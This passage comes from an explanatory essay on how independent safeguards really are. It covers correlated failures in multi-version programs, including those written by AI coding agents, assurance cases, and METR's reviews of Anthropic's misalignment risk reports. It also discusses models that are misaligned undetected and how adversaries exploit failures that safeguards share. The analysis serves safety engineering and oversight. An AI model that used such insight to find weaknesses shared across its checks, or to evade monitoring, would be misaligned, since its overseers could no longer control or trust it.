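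A third safeguard with the same weakness would only lower this to about once in 1,000, whereas three independent safeguards would lower it to one in a million. When safeguards share a cause of failure, removing that cause helps far more than adding another layer. Here, the company could give the authority to raise the bank's cap to someone who never receives messages from the agent.

Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Some engineers hoped to get very reliable software by running several versions of a program and following the majority. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defense program from one specification, without communicating, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Each version was very reliable,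 but the versions often failed on the same cases. Two or more failed in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

Programmers can make the same mistake without copying each other. Littlewood and Strigini add the subtler point that some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the other versions are more likely than usual to fail on it too.

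### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

AI makes extra versions of a program easy to produce, so Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test, and 27 of those programs then made no mistakes in a million cases. But two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently.

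Most of the joint failures came from one geometry error. The task called for the smallest circle containing three given points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Using tools from different companies did not reliably prevent shared failures. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

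Majority voting still improved reliability, reducing the average number of failures per million cases from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The gain is useful, but one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and the other two programs in a group could usually outvote it. If failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once in a million cases.

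Butler and Finelli explain why, for very reliable systems, a company can't confirm that its safeguards are independent by testing them together. Suppose several versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, any two versions should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing will most likely show no joint failure. The testers would conclude that the versions were independent and would underestimate the risk by a factor of several hundred.

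An adversary makes joint failures more likely by looking for them, as happened with the false proof that exploited unrelated mistakes in two proof checkers. The best protection is to choose safeguards that have little in common. A second payment check, written by another AI from the same policy, would probably misread the same ambiguous sentence. The bank's cap is cruder, but it avoids that misreading because the bank's programmers have never seen the company's policy.

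### Assurance cases and the Nimrod

Engineers often put all this evidence together in an assurance case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the office agent, the main claim might be that it cannot cost the company more than 40,000 euros in any thirty days. Narrower claims would support it, each with its own evidence: a proof that the payment program counts correctly, a written agreement that the bank accepts no emailed orders, and a record of who may change the limits. A critic can then challenge each item separately and see whether any evidence is missing, such as the bank's agreement.

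Assurance cases have a mixed record. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod already had a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, the Nimrod Review (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger. The people preparing it had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. They looked for evidence to support that assumption, and the work turned into a paperwork exercise.

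A good record deserves some weight, but less than people tend to give it. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*. An observer who starts with no opinion should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. This estimate holds only if the eleventh project is like the first ten. Combining a good record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but in their analysis the improvement is not dramatic.

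### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI developers have started to publish documents that resemble assurance cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by taking harmful actions of their own. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating from very low to low.

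Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment, meaning AI behavior that conflicts with what its developers intended, into eight claims and grades most of them in words such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely". One claim concerns the case that matters most for external controls, a model that is misaligned in every setting without anybody knowing. Anthropic considers this very unlikely. If it did happen, the report rates catastrophic harm as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which is a much weaker claim than saying the controls would work regardless of the model's alignment.

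METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

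The reason for concluding that risk is low matters as much as the conclusion, because it determines how long the conclusion will hold. Strong safeguards may keep the risk low for the next model too, but if the risk is low because the current model lacks some ability, the next model may well have that ability.

The review has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed none, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Examples found only in the internal version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public report would have had too much confidence in the monitoring.

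METR had much more access when it later reviewed another part of the same document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside review is useful even when it agrees with the main conclusion, because it can show which supporting claims are weak.

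### Wording that fits the evidence

A developer can usually avoid overclaiming by stating the harm, the conditions and the evidence in the same sentence. For the payment program, that might look like this:

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 clean runs on realistic requests | "We saw no failures in 10,000 realistic requests, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably below 0.03%." | "The program does not fail." |
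| 30 hired attackers, all unsuccessful | "None of 30 attackers got through in a week each. We have not tested stronger attackers." | "The program is secure." |
| A machine-checked proof | "This version never forwards a 21st payment in a day if the assumptions listed here are true." | "The agent cannot overspend." |
| Two safeguards | "We estimate that both fail together about once in 900 times, assuming that a tenth of failures have a shared cause." | "Both fail together only once in 10,000 times." |
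| An assurance case with an outside review | "We judge the risk to be low for this model and this use, mainly because the model lacks certain abilities. We will review this before changing the model." | "The system is safe." |

The word "impossible" belongs in statements about a formal model, for example that no sequence of requests can make the modeled program exceed its count. A claim about the company's money also needs to state the conditions under which it holds. These should be next to the claim, because people who repeat it leave out anything in an appendix.

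Sometimes the evidence supports only a weaker claim than customers or regulators want. Littlewood and Strigini thought society could then either decline to use the system or openly accept a higher risk, at least at first. They regarded accepting the higher risk as a political decision, which engineers should not disguise by overstating the technical evidence.
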